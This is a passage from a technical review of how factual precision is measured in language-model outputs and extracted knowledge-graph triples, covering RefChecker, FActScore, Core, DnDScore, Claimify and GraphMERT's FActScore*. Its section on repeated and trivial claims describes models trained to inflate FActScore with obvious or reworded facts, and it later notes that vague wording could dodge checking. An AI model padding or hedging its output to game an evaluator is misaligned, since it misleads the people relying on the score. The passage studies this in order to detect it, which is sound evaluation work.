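In RefChecker, which Hu and colleagues built in 2024, an extractor turns the response into triples, and a checker labels each one Entailment, Neutral or Contradiction against a reference text. They preferred triples to atomic facts, which they call "sub-sentences", because it is hard to define where a sub-sentence should begin and end. That also makes it hard to write good examples for an extractor to imitate.

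They tested seven models in three settings, with 100 tasks in each:

- **Zero Context:** the model answers a question from memory, and the reference is a Wikipedia paragraph that the model does not see.
- **Noisy Context:** the model receives documents from a web search, some of them irrelevant, and these are also the reference.
- **Accurate Context:** the model receives a clean text to summarise, answer questions about or extract information from, and this text is the reference.

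Human annotators labelled about 11,000 triples from 2,100 responses. Two people labelled 23% of the triples and agreed on 95% of those. The average share of contradictions fell from 25% with no context to 13% with noisy context and 6% with accurate context. The tasks also differed between settings, so the context may not account for the whole drop.

To compare units, Hu and colleagues split the same responses into sentences, sub-sentences and triples. Seven checkers judged the pieces, and the zero-tolerance rule turned their labels into one for each response. On F1 averaged over the three labels, checking sentences scored about 5 points higher than checking whole responses, and checking triples about 10 points higher. Sub-sentences scored 3.5 points lower than sentences, only slightly above whole responses. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between sub-sentences and partly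 to poor extraction, since the format is so loose.

Under a zero-tolerance rule, one contradiction has the same effect as five, so overlap can't have hurt the result simply by counting an error twice. But it could have given the checkers more chances to make a mistake. A factual precision score, by contrast, counts every copy of a claim. The comparison may also have favoured triples, because the annotators had labelled triples, and anything the extractor missed would also have been missing from the human labels.

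RefChecker's results depend on its extractor. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to grade several extractors on the share of extracted triples that were faithful to the response and the share of the response's claims that the extractor found. GPT-4 scored 92.4% and 88.6%. Mistral, a small open model, scored 82.2% and 68.2%, and further training raised this to 90.5% and 84.8%. An extractor that misses almost a third of the claims can raise or lower the measured factual precision, depending on whether the missed claims are mostly false or mostly true.

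### How far to split

Wanner and colleagues illustrate good and bad splitting with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and not a food critic. A full split gives four claims, two of them true, for a score of 50%. An extractor that splits the sentence only into "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic" gives two false claims and a score of 0%. One that keeps only "mathematician" gives a score of 100%. The extractor must split finely, cover the whole sentence, and add no claims of its own. One of their faulty examples includes the claim that Babbage was a dancer.

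Their own method borrows Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of one thing or a relation between things. They rewrote the 21 examples in the FActScore splitting prompt so that each claim describes either a property of one thing or a relation between two, which is close to a triple. The rewritten prompt produced the 42.3 supported claims per biography, compared with about 32 for the original. They treat a higher number as a sign of better splitting, but an extractor could also raise it by repeating claims.

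It isn't clear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It divides naturally into one claim for each state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that finer splitting consistently improves fact-checking.

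### Repeated and trivial claims

If "California exists" counts as a claim, a model can raise its score by writing more sentences like it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to do this. They trained one version of each to write biographies full of obvious statements and another to repeat easy facts in different words. The table compares their FActScores with and without Core, a filter that removes such claims.

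| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model must first generate at least one correct fact about the person to repeat.

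Core works between the extractor and the judge. It gives each claim a weight and picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No claim in the set may imply another, and a minimum share of the set must follow from the sentences the claims came from. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | h)

where h is a statement that would be true of anyone in the data, such as "this person exists". If there are several such statements, Core uses the one that makes c most probable. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6.

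In the FActScore prompt, for example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", so Core can keep only one of these claims. It keeps the second because it is harder to guess. Core can also prevent a model from getting credit for covering every possibility. If a response states that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of the two claims must be right, so the score is 50%. If the extractor also lists the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects that claim instead of the other two because it is very unlikely, and the score is 0%.

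Padding seems to matter less when nobody is trying to raise the score. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied Core to the ordinary biographies from the twelve models. Core reduced the average number of claims from 43.5 to 24.0, but the average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so the redundant claims were evidently about as accurate as the rest. A developer who trains a model to get a high FActScore can't assume this, because the training rewards padding.

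### Claims that need their context

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact, but also requires it to be understandable without the surrounding text. These requirements conflict because a claim often needs extra information to make sense by itself.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe a response about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that claims "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a judge might find an article about an athlete with the same name and accept the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies the right person. Adding her date of birth and club would be too much detail, since many articles about her omit those facts and could no longer support the whole claim. Gunjal and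 Durrett therefore recommend rewriting the claim as a "molecular" fact. Among the rewrites m that identify the right person or event, this is the one that maximises |E(m)|, the number of documents that fully support m.

The test used 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic facts, 74.7% for molecular facts and 76.2% for a simpler rewriting prompt, though the simpler prompt tended to add too much detail. In a human review of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular versions were clear and had no unnecessary detail, compared with 16% of the simpler prompt's versions. On unsupported claims, accuracy was only 22.4% for atomic facts and 38.8% for molecular facts.

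Extra details can also make a judge reject a correct claim. In one example, the original claim is that an album came out in 2018, and the rewrite also calls it a compilation. If the evidence confirms the year but not that the album is a compilation, the judge may reject the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that 1.7% to 9.6% of rewrites have this problem, depending on the prompt.

*DnDScore* gives the judge a short claim to check and a fuller version that explains what the claim refers to. Wanner and colleagues compared this with judging claims alone, using several orders of splitting and rewriting. They kept the biographies, source and judge model the same throughout.

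| How they prepared the claims | Claim judged alone | Claim judged with context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewrite | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewrite, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Split and rewrite in one step | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The scores range from 33.0% to 61.5%. These biographies have no human labels, so there is no way to tell which score is closest to the truth. The highest score may be inflated because rewriting the text before splitting it can repeat the same easy fact. If two rewritten sentences both mention that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker, that fact is counted as correct twice.

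In the one-step method, adding context changed 16.5% of the verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Some of these changes were clearly improvements. The judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" on its own but accepted it with Susan Sarandon's name. In a related comparison, where the judge saw only the rewritten claim, almost half of the changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun. But more context could also make a judge more lenient. One rewrite described Prince Daniel of Sweden as "a sibling of Prince Carl Philip", and the judge accepted the whole claim, although Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

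Rewriting a claim can add background knowledge before the judge checks it. Gunjal and Durrett's method uses GPT-4's background knowledge to check whether several people share a name. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this may introduce errors, and prefer to take the missing context from the response itself. They also argue that missing context only matters if adding it would change the verdict. Suppose a response says that John Smith supported government regulation during a podcast about electric cars. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast, a judge might find that Smith opposes regulation elsewhere and wrongly reject the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson compared verdicts with and without the fullest possible context for four extraction methods. Between 78% and 81% of the claims passed, so the choice of method made little difference.

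### Sentences with nothing to check

Long answers also contain opinions, advice and introductory remarks. If an extractor turns these into claims, no source will support them and the score will fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. In their test sample, 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. They compared their extractor, Claimify, with DnD, the one-step method from *DnDScore*, and with the extractors from two other fact-checking systems, SAFE and VeriScore.

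| Method | Extracted claims from sentences with nothing to check | Missed sentences with factual claims | Extracted claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 97.3% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| SAFE | 93.5% | 0.5% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 2.1% | 32.2% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 11.7% | 6.1% | 99.0% |

The prompts for DnD and SAFE don't explain what to do when a sentence has no factual claim, and both methods almost always produce one anyway. VeriScore avoids this but misses about a third of the sentences that should be checked. Claimify is the best compromise in this test, but its developers designed it and used the same GPT-4o model for the extraction and most of the grading. They checked the grading of 80 claims by hand and disagreed with five decisions on whether a claim followed from the text.

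Claimify first removes anything that isn't verifiable, then checks for ambiguity, then splits the sentence. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. For example, a sentence about AI advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B" doesn't make clear whether both companies did both. Dropping such sentences prevents the judge from checking the wrong interpretation, but a model could avoid scrutiny by writing vaguely, so it would make sense to report the share of dropped sentences along with the score.

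### Matching words and matching meaning

When a system extracts triples from a document, the simplest way to check whether the document supports them is to search it for the same words. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, using triples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from Volvo's 2024 annual report. An exact text search failed to find 65.2% of the heads (which they call subjects) and 22.5% of the tails in the passages they came from. Taken alone, this would suggest that the model had invented most of the heads.

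A manual check showed that most of these were false alarms, because the model had often replaced a pronoun with the name it stood for or changed the form of a word. Wesslund and colleagues then had a language model review every term that the text search couldn't find. The share of invented subjects fell to 1.6%, and the share of invented tails to 0.24%. The text search had therefore counted triples as unfaithful for rewriting that made them easier to understand. The team checked only ten of the reviewing model's decisions by hand. All ten were correct, but with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70%.

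Even the improved test only checks whether each term is in the passage, not whether the passage supports the triple. One of their example passages gives Volvo's net cash as "SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn", where the number in brackets is normally the previous year's. A triple giving this year's net cash as 27.5 would pass because both terms are in the passage. Their test for invented relations rejects (Net cash, driven_by, investing activities), although the passage supports it, because "driven_by" is not on the list of permitted relations. Neither test checks whether a permitted relation fits its head and tail, so a malformed triple can pass both.

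A failed extraction can also look like an invented claim. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) extracted triples from both news articles and their summaries and compared them to detect unsupported content. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported summaries, was 53%, when guessing would give 50%. An earlier method that extracted triples only from the summaries had scored 71.5%. Agrawal thinks the likely reason is that the new program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. A simpler method used whole sentences instead of triples, replaced pronouns with names, and included one neighbouring sentence on each side. It scored 70% and took about half an hour, compared with eight hours for the triples. The study was small, but it suggests that evaluators should report failed extractions separately from unsupported claims.

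### Splitting only when necessary

Some newer methods don't split every sentence in a separate step. *CLATTER* (2025) has the judge split a claim and check the parts in a single call. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence as the unit and looks more closely only at complicated ones.

ElementCheck first removes sentences that contain nothing to check and replaces pronouns with names. A model then marks which pairs of entities each remaining sentence connects, without naming the relation. The pairs form a graph. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each pair separately, using the full sentence as context so it doesn't lose dates, negation or conditions. The sentence fails if the evidence contradicts any pair and passes if it supports them all. If some pairs remain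 unclear, the system turns those parts of the sentence into new claims, searches for more evidence and checks again.

Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore and FastFact, which both split text into claims. On 2,468 sentences that all three systems covered, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 57.1% with three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), compared with 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. With only two labels (supported and not supported), ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore was therefore in distinguishing refuted sentences from those with not enough information, which doesn't affect factual precision because both count as failures.

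With GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck needed about 26 model calls per response, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. However, the graph may not be a good way to choose which sentences to check more closely. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues sent 37% of the sentences for closer checking. Choosing them by graph gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1% with two labels. Choosing the same number at random, by length or by number of entities gave results within one percentage point of that.

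Scoring whole sentences also usually gives a lower score than scoring facts or triples from the same text, because one error makes the whole sentence fail. The sentence about Tarivex would fail because of its one wrong date, even though most of it is correct. A share of supported sentences therefore shouldn't be compared directly with a share of supported facts or triples.

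## The same triples scored with and without general knowledge

The rule for accepting a claim can change the score even when the unit stays the same. Belova and colleagues measured this with GraphMERT, the small medical model from the naringenin example. Two judges scored the same triples under both the context-only and general-truth standards.

The triples came from four knowledge graphs about diabetes, all extracted from research abstracts. GraphMERT, which has 80 million parameters, produced one graph. Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, produced the baseline by generating triples directly from the abstracts. Grok 4 Fast, a far larger model, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller one, each supplied 100,000 triples for reference.

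### FActScore* and its two prompts

Belova and colleagues call their measure FActScore*, with an asterisk because its prompt departs from the original. If G is a knowledge graph, τ a triple in it and C(τ) the passage the triple came from, then:

f(τ) = 1 if C(τ) supports τ, and 0 otherwise

FActScore*(G) = the average of f(τ) over all triples in G

This score averages over claims, whereas FActScore averages over responses and uses a search component to choose the evidence. If a system extracted the same triple from several passages, the judge checks it against each passage and every check counts, so an error that the baseline repeated across many passages lowers its score each time. The baseline graph has 272,346 distinct triples but 515,460 checks, about 1.9 per triple. GraphMERT's has 109,293 distinct triples and 138,201 checks, about 1.3 per triple.

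The formula mentions only support, but the prompt sets three tests, and a triple must pass them all:

- **Logical alignment:** the tail must make sense with the head and relation, and the relation must suit the kinds of things it connects.
- **Context support:** the passage should support the triple.
- **Knowledge value:** the triple must add new and medically meaningful information.

The general-truth prompt has one extra condition for acceptance, which the paper marks in colour. It is evidently the sentence in the context-support test that tells the judge to allow statements that are "factual and general truth". They need not match the passage perfectly, but the judge should still avoid contradictions. Let L, S and V stand for passing the three tests, T for being generally true, and X for contradicting the passage. The two rules are then:

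context-only: accept if L and S and V

general-truth: accept if L and V and (S, or T without X)

The first test is meant to catch malformed triples, but it requires even the context-only judge to have some background knowledge, since the passage won't explain what the relations mean. Models can easily disagree about those meanings. Belova and colleagues gave three models a passage about brain scans of people with chronic kidney disease and asked for the disease's "finding site". GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered with the cerebellar gray matter, where the scans showed abnormalities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with the kidney, because the relation normally names the place where a disease occurs.

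The third test has little to do with factual precision, because it lets a judge reject a true, supported and well-formed triple for being too obvious. The judge has no access to the rest of the graph, so it can't check whether the information is new. A FActScore* of 70% therefore means that 70% of the checks passed all three tests, and the other 30% may include accurate triples.

### Two judges, four graphs

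Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash served as judges. The table gives the FActScore* of each graph in percent.

| Graph | Qwen3-32B, context-only | Qwen3-32B, general-truth | Gemini, context-only | Gemini, general-truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (baseline) | 40.2 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| GraphMERT | 69.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4 | 79.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 57.6 |

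With Qwen3-32B as the judge, crediting general truths raised the baseline's score by 7.9 points and GraphMERT's by 2.4. Grok 4 Fast's scores barely changed. With Gemini, GraphMERT's score rose by 4.3 points, while the other three graphs' scores fell by about five points each.

Qwen3-32B rejected most of its own triples. Belova and colleagues found that it often chose relations by how their names sounded, repeated malformed triples across passages, and attached many relations to one pair of terms. For obesity and diabetes it proposed seven, including "part_of" and "has_component", although only "associated_with" was valid. It also produced (diabetes, has_method, mammography) because an abstract mentioned both terms. These examples are mainly errors of form, so the baseline's 40.2% doesn't mean the abstracts failed to support the other 59.8%.

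Qwen3-14B's graph beat the baseline in three of the four columns, but Belova and colleagues don't consider it better. Its triples often had short, general tails such as "disease" or "complication", which a judge could find compatible with a passage while giving little weight to the head and relation. If the judges did this, they weren't applying the logical-alignment test reliably.

### Why a looser rule gave lower scores

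A consistent judge can't give a lower score under the looser rule, yet the score fell in four of the eight comparisons. In those four, the judge either rejected some triples that it accepted under the stricter rule or gave fewer usable answers.

For Gemini, a large part of the problem was that many replies contained no clear yes or no, and FActScore* counts these as failures. The last column below excludes them and gives the share of definite verdicts that were "yes".

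| Graph and standard | Yes | No | No verdict | Yes among definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, context-only | 49.1% | 41.7% | 9.2% | 54.1% |
| Baseline, general-truth | 44.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 59.5% |
| GraphMERT, context-only | 79.7% | 18.3% | 2.0% | 81.3% |
| GraphMERT, general-truth | 84.0% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 86.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast, context-only | 73.3% | 8.0% | 18.7% | 90.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast, general-truth | 67.9% | 6.6% | 25.5% | 91.1% |
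| Qwen3-14B, context-only | 62.4% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, general-truth | 57.6% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 76.0% |

Among definite verdicts, acceptance rose for all four graphs. For the baseline, the rate rose from 49.1 ÷ (49.1 + 41.7) = 54.1% to 44.3 ÷ (44.3 + 30.2) = 59.5%. The drop in its published score from 49.1% to 44.3% therefore isn't evidence that Gemini became stricter.

The 5.4-point difference between 54.1% and 59.5% also doesn't measure the effect of the looser rule, because the two figures describe different sets of triples. Between the two runs, the baseline's "yes" replies fell by 4.8 points and its "no" replies by 11.5, while no-verdict replies rose by 16.2. Gemini could have produced these totals without changing any "no" to "yes", if most of the triples that lost a verdict had previously received a "no". For GraphMERT, at least 2.3% of triples must have changed in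 the expected direction, from "no" to "yes", because "yes" replies rose by 4.3 points and only 2.0% of triples had lacked a verdict before.

A safer approach is to calculate the score twice, counting every missing verdict first as a rejection and then as an acceptance. The baseline's score then lies between 49.1% and 58.3% under the context-only standard and between 44.3% and 69.7% under the general-truth standard. The second range contains the first, so Gemini's results can't show whether crediting general truths helped the baseline. GraphMERT still beat the baseline under both standards, since its lowest possible scores, 79.7% and 84.0%, are above the baseline's highest.

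GraphMERT's lead over Grok 4 Fast is less secure. GraphMERT is ahead in Gemini's published scores, but Grok 4 Fast is ahead when only definite verdicts are counted and in both of Qwen3-32B's columns. Much of GraphMERT's apparent lead comes from counting missing answers as failures. The original FActScore code would count some of these replies as acceptances.

Belova and colleagues don't explain why the extra condition produced more no-verdict replies. It requires the judge to be flexible about the passage and to avoid contradicting it, which may have made borderline cases harder to settle.

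They give no similar breakdown for Qwen3-32B, whose score for the Qwen3-14B graph fell from 46.4% to 45.7%. They ran Qwen3-32B with a setting that makes its replies slightly random, so some verdicts would change even with an identical prompt. But across 100,000 triples, that randomness would typically change the difference by only about 0.2 points. The new wording probably turned some acceptances into rejections or missing answers. For example, a judge might treat "general truth" as an extra requirement and reject a finding that the passage supports but comes from one small study.

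### ValidityScore

FActScore* combines form and support in one verdict. Belova and colleagues also wanted to measure form separately, meaning whether a triple uses its relation as the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, would. They illustrate this with the beta-receptor, a protein on the surface of cells:

- (beta-receptor, part_of, plasma membrane) is valid, because the receptor is a physical part of the membrane.
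- (beta-receptor, part_of, adrenergic signaling) is invalid, because it makes a physical structure part of a process.
- (beta-receptor, part_of, human) is plausible but still invalid, because the whole should be a specific structure and not an entire organism.

For ValidityScore, a judge sees a list of triples without any passages, marks each as valid or not ("yes", "no" or "maybe"), and gives a very short reason. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The prompt doesn't define the relations or mention rules like those in the beta-receptor examples, so the judge must rely on its background knowledge. The prompt also doesn't separate form from truth, so a judge could reasonably answer "no" to a well-formed triple that it considers false.

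The table shows the results in percent. It leaves out missing answers, which were at most 2.2%. "Seed graph" refers to the 28,533 UMLS triples that GraphMERT learned from.

| Graph | Qwen3-32B: yes | maybe | no | Gemini: yes | maybe | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 33.6 | 0.3 |
| Seed graph | 53.4 | 10.0 | 34.7 | 82.5 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| GraphMERT | 68.7 | 18.3 | 10.8 | 81.3 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
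| Grok 4 Fast | 56.9 | 21.9 | 21.2 | 68.8 | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.8 | 21.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 0.9 |

The seed graph is the best available check on the judges, because its triples come from the vocabularies whose rules ValidityScore is supposed to test. Qwen3-32B rated only 53.4% of them valid and rejected 34.7%. GraphMERT scored 15 points higher than the seed triples it was imitating. Some seed triples may be wrong because software matched terms from the abstracts to UMLS entries imperfectly, but Gemini rejected only 1.1% of the same triples. Qwen3-32B's ratings evidently don't measure whether a triple follows UMLS, but perhaps something closer to whether it sounds right to a reader who doesn't know the special meanings of these relations.

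Gemini rarely answered "no" for any graph and used "maybe" instead. GraphMERT still scored well above the baseline with both judges, so that comparison is more trustworthy than either judge's percentages.

In a further experiment, form and support moved in opposite directions. Belova and colleagues retrained GraphMERT with the baseline graph in place of the UMLS seed. Its FActScore*, with Qwen3-32B judging by context only, rose from 69.8% to 74.4%, while its ValidityScore fell from 68.7% to 58.0%. Judged by FActScore* alone, the flawed seed graph would appear to have produced better triples.

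### Rescoring after removing malformed triples

Belova and colleagues next removed the triples that failed the validity check and ran FActScore* again with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The baseline kept 43.0% of its triples, the same as its share of "yes" answers, so the clean-up evidently removed the "maybe" triples too. The last column below is the difference between the two standards multiplied by the number of triples.

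| Graph | Triples scored | Context-only | General-truth | Difference | Extra triples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before | 515,460 | 40.2% | 48.1% | 7.9 | about 40,700 |
| Baseline, after | 221,632 | 55.6% | 71.9% | 16.3 | about 36,100 |
| GraphMERT, before | 138,201 | 69.8% | 72.2% | 2.4 | about 3,300 |
| GraphMERT, after | 96,020 | 76.9% | 80.2% | 3.3 | about 3,200 |

Cleaning raised the baseline by 15.4 points under the context-only standard and by 23.8 under the general-truth standard. The larger gain isn't good evidence for Belova and colleagues' inference that Qwen3-32B relies heavily on background knowledge when it generates a graph, though the inference may be true.

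The number of extra triples accepted under the general-truth rule fell slightly, from about 40,700 to 36,100. The percentage doubled because the clean-up removed more than half of the graph, but few of the triples that only the general-truth rule accepted. This is to be expected, because Qwen3-32B did both the clean-up and the scoring. In the clean-up, it kept the triples it judged valid without seeing a source. It then scored the remaining triples under a rule that let it accept any it judged generally true. A triple that passes the first check is likely to pass the second, wherever the extractor got it from.

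There are three possible explanations for the remaining 16.3 points. Qwen3-32B may have added facts from memory when it extracted the triples. It may also have made reasonable inferences from the abstracts that the context-only judge was too strict to accept. Or the judge may have accepted some unsupported triples because they resembled facts from its training, which is especially likely when the extractor and the judge are the same model. The scores alone can't separate these possibilities. A better test would change some facts in the abstracts, run the extractor again, and count how often it wrote the original fact instead of the changed one.

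The rescoring also shows how much the two measures differ on form. If the judge's verdicts stayed roughly the same between runs, about 29% of the triples removed from the baseline and about 54% of those removed from GraphMERT had already passed the context-only FActScore*, which includes the logical-alignment test. Qwen3-32B had accepted these triples when given the passage but answered "no" or "maybe" without it.

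### How fair was the comparison?

Qwen3-32B generated the baseline graph, helped build GraphMERT's, and judged both. For GraphMERT's graph, it found the head terms, chose suitable relations, and combined GraphMERT's word fragments into tails. The prompt for that last step instructed it to keep only tails that fitted the head and relation, had support, and added valuable knowledge. These are almost the same three criteria it later used to judge the triples. GraphMERT's triples had therefore already passed a similar check, while the baseline's prompt included no such check.

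GraphMERT gained less than the baseline from a rule that credits general truths, even though its helper's prompt also allowed "well-established medical knowledge" that the passage didn't spell out. The baseline extractor had to use only the abstracts. The likely reason is a filter that discarded GraphMERT's triples if they weren't similar enough in meaning to their passages. The filter cut the output from 1,536,581 candidates to 138,201, or 9%. Belova and colleagues warn that setting the threshold too low lets too many general truths into the graph. The baseline went through no such filter, so the small difference between GraphMERT's two scores may be due more to the filter than to the model.

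The judge also saw different amounts of text for the two systems. GraphMERT's passages were 128 tokens long, while the baseline extractor worked with chunks of up to 2,000. It isn't clear which system this favoured, because a longer source is more likely to contain support for a triple but also gives the judge more to search through and the extractor more unrelated terms to connect.

Some of the baseline's mistakes may have come from its instructions. The extraction prompt gave one example for each of 35 relations but no definitions, whereas GraphMERT's helper received explanations of several relations. One of the prompt's examples was (chronic kidney disease, cause_of, renal retinopathy). Belova and colleagues later list this triple among the baseline's malformed output because "renal retinopathy" isn't a standard term, but the extractor may have copied it from the prompt.

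GraphMERT still leads the baseline by about 30 points under the context-only standard with either judge. It also kept some of that lead when a much weaker helper model, Qwen3-4B, assembled the triples. On 9,000 of those triples, it scored 61.5% by context only and 62.0% with general truths. But the experiment compares a system that checks and filters its output with one that doesn't. Measuring GraphMERT's own contribution would require applying the same checks to the baseline's triples.

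Belova and colleagues report no human labels to test either score against. They also used GPT-5 to assess every triple about two topics, insulin-like growth factor 1 and the glucocorticoid receptor. It rated 30 of GraphMERT's 50 triples valid, compared with 12 of the baseline's 53. The samples were small enough for people to inspect, but the published verdicts are GPT-5's, and the summary table doesn't always match them. For the baseline's triples about the glucocorticoid receptor, the table shows 12 "maybe" and 8 "no", while the full list shows 2 "maybe" and 18 "no".

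They also tested whether the graphs helped a model answer medical questions. On 69 questions related to diabetes, accuracy was 59.4% with GraphMERT's graph and 50.2% with the baseline's, a difference of about six questions. They had used this test to choose GraphMERT's settings, and with one of the other settings they tried, the baseline scored about three points higher. The result is encouraging, but the difference is too small and the test too closely tied to the tuning to confirm the FActScore* results.

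### Keeping the questions apart

A single yes-or-no judgment can't show whether a triple failed because it was malformed, unsupported or trivial. Several newer designs record these problems separately.

In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract triples from Wikipedia passages and use them to answer questions. Their judge first checks whether each triple is faithful to the passage. Its prompt allows paraphrases and strictly logical inferences but not outside knowledge, and a fact known only from elsewhere counts as hallucinated. The judge then checks the faithful triples for "soundness", looking for unclear references, trivial content, vagueness, broken structure and reversed roles.

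Separating the two checks matters most for AutoSchemaKG, an earlier extraction system tested for comparison. Only 35.6% of its triples passed both checks. The judge marked 11.0% as hallucinated and found soundness problems in 53.4%. A developer who saw only the combined score might focus on reducing invented facts, even though soundness is the larger problem.

Noonan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing unfaithful triples. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 36.2% to 38.4% for one of their two models and from 41.2% to 43.6% for the other. This is modest evidence against keeping unsupported triples just because some may be true. But the judge didn't record which of the removed triples were true, so the improvement could have come entirely from removing false ones.

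The source can also vary in size, from one chunk of a document to several. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes CrossAug, which looks for facts that no single chunk contains. In the novel *Voodoo Planet*, for example, one chunk describes a swamp and others describe a battle, so a system must read them together to work out that the battle takes place in the swamp. CrossAug requires a language model to list the chunks that support each new triple and discards any triple without a valid citation.

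Zhang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, check 4,000 of these triples. It marked 84.35% as accurate according to the document and 81.54% as supported by the cited chunks. If both figures cover roughly the same triples, at least about 3% were correct but had the wrong citation. What Zhang and colleagues call "factual correctness" is still a form of source support, with the document as the source. For a novel, no other kind of truth would make much sense. Both percentages leave out replies that the software couldn't interpret, whereas FActScore* counts them as failures.

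Unlike GraphMERT's evaluation, this one includes human labels. Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 triples themselves and compared their answers with the judge's. The F1 scores were 0.940 for accuracy and 0.899 for citations, but F1 can be high even when a judge accepts everything. If people accepted about 82% of the citations, a judge that accepted every one would score about 0.90. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for agreement by chance. It was 0.765 for accuracy and 0.781 for citations, where 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that the judge could tell correct triples and citations from incorrect ones.

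*TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) proposes different kinds of tests for whether the source supports a triple, whether the triple follows the rules of the vocabulary, and whether it conflicts with other triples. To test support, a model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that the passage implies each triple, and the score is the average of these probabilities. Two triples can each be supported by their own passage and still contradict each other. A judge that sees only one triple and one passage would miss this, so finding conflicts requires a program that examines the whole graph.

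Under the test of vocabulary rules, which doesn't use a model's judgment, a triple passes if its relation is on the permitted list and its head and tail are of types permitted for that relation. This test would reject (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area) but might not reject (beta-receptor, part_of, human), where the problem is the level of detail. The test also requires the type of each term. In Belova and colleagues' data, automatic matching found a UMLS entry for only about 48% of 117,317 head terms, so many triples would need some other check.

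TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of triples that a system extracted from at least two documents. This could help find general truths without relying on the judge's own knowledge. The triple linking NAFLD with obesity could earn credit because other abstracts make the same connection, and a reader could look them up. But agreement between documents isn't proof, since authors copy each other's mistakes, and a true triple may appear in only one document if the discovery is new.

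Another option is to give true additions their own label, as Perez did with "recall". A knowledge graph could label common knowledge separately, so that a textbook fact would count as neither an invention nor a finding from the cited abstract.

### The case for crediting general truth

The best justification for the general-truth standard is that GraphMERT is meant to learn from 350,000 abstracts and connect concepts that never appear together in one passage. Belova and colleagues say that the looser prompt accounts for these links, while the context-only prompt limits the evidence to the local text. A 128-token passage that starts and ends mid-sentence is a poor test of such a system. Abstracts also leave out what specialists already know, so a judge given the context-only prompt may reject facts that no doctor would dispute.

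But GraphMERT also gives each triple a citation. If a triple passes only because the judge considers it generally true, a user who follows the citation will find no support for it and will have no other reference to check.

The rule also helps most with facts for which the graph is least useful, because a judge is more likely to recognise textbook facts than findings about a rare disease or a new drug. If a system adds an unsupported textbook fact and an equally accurate unsupported detail from recent research, the judge may credit only the textbook fact. Training a system to raise this score would therefore reward padding, as training to raise FActScore does.

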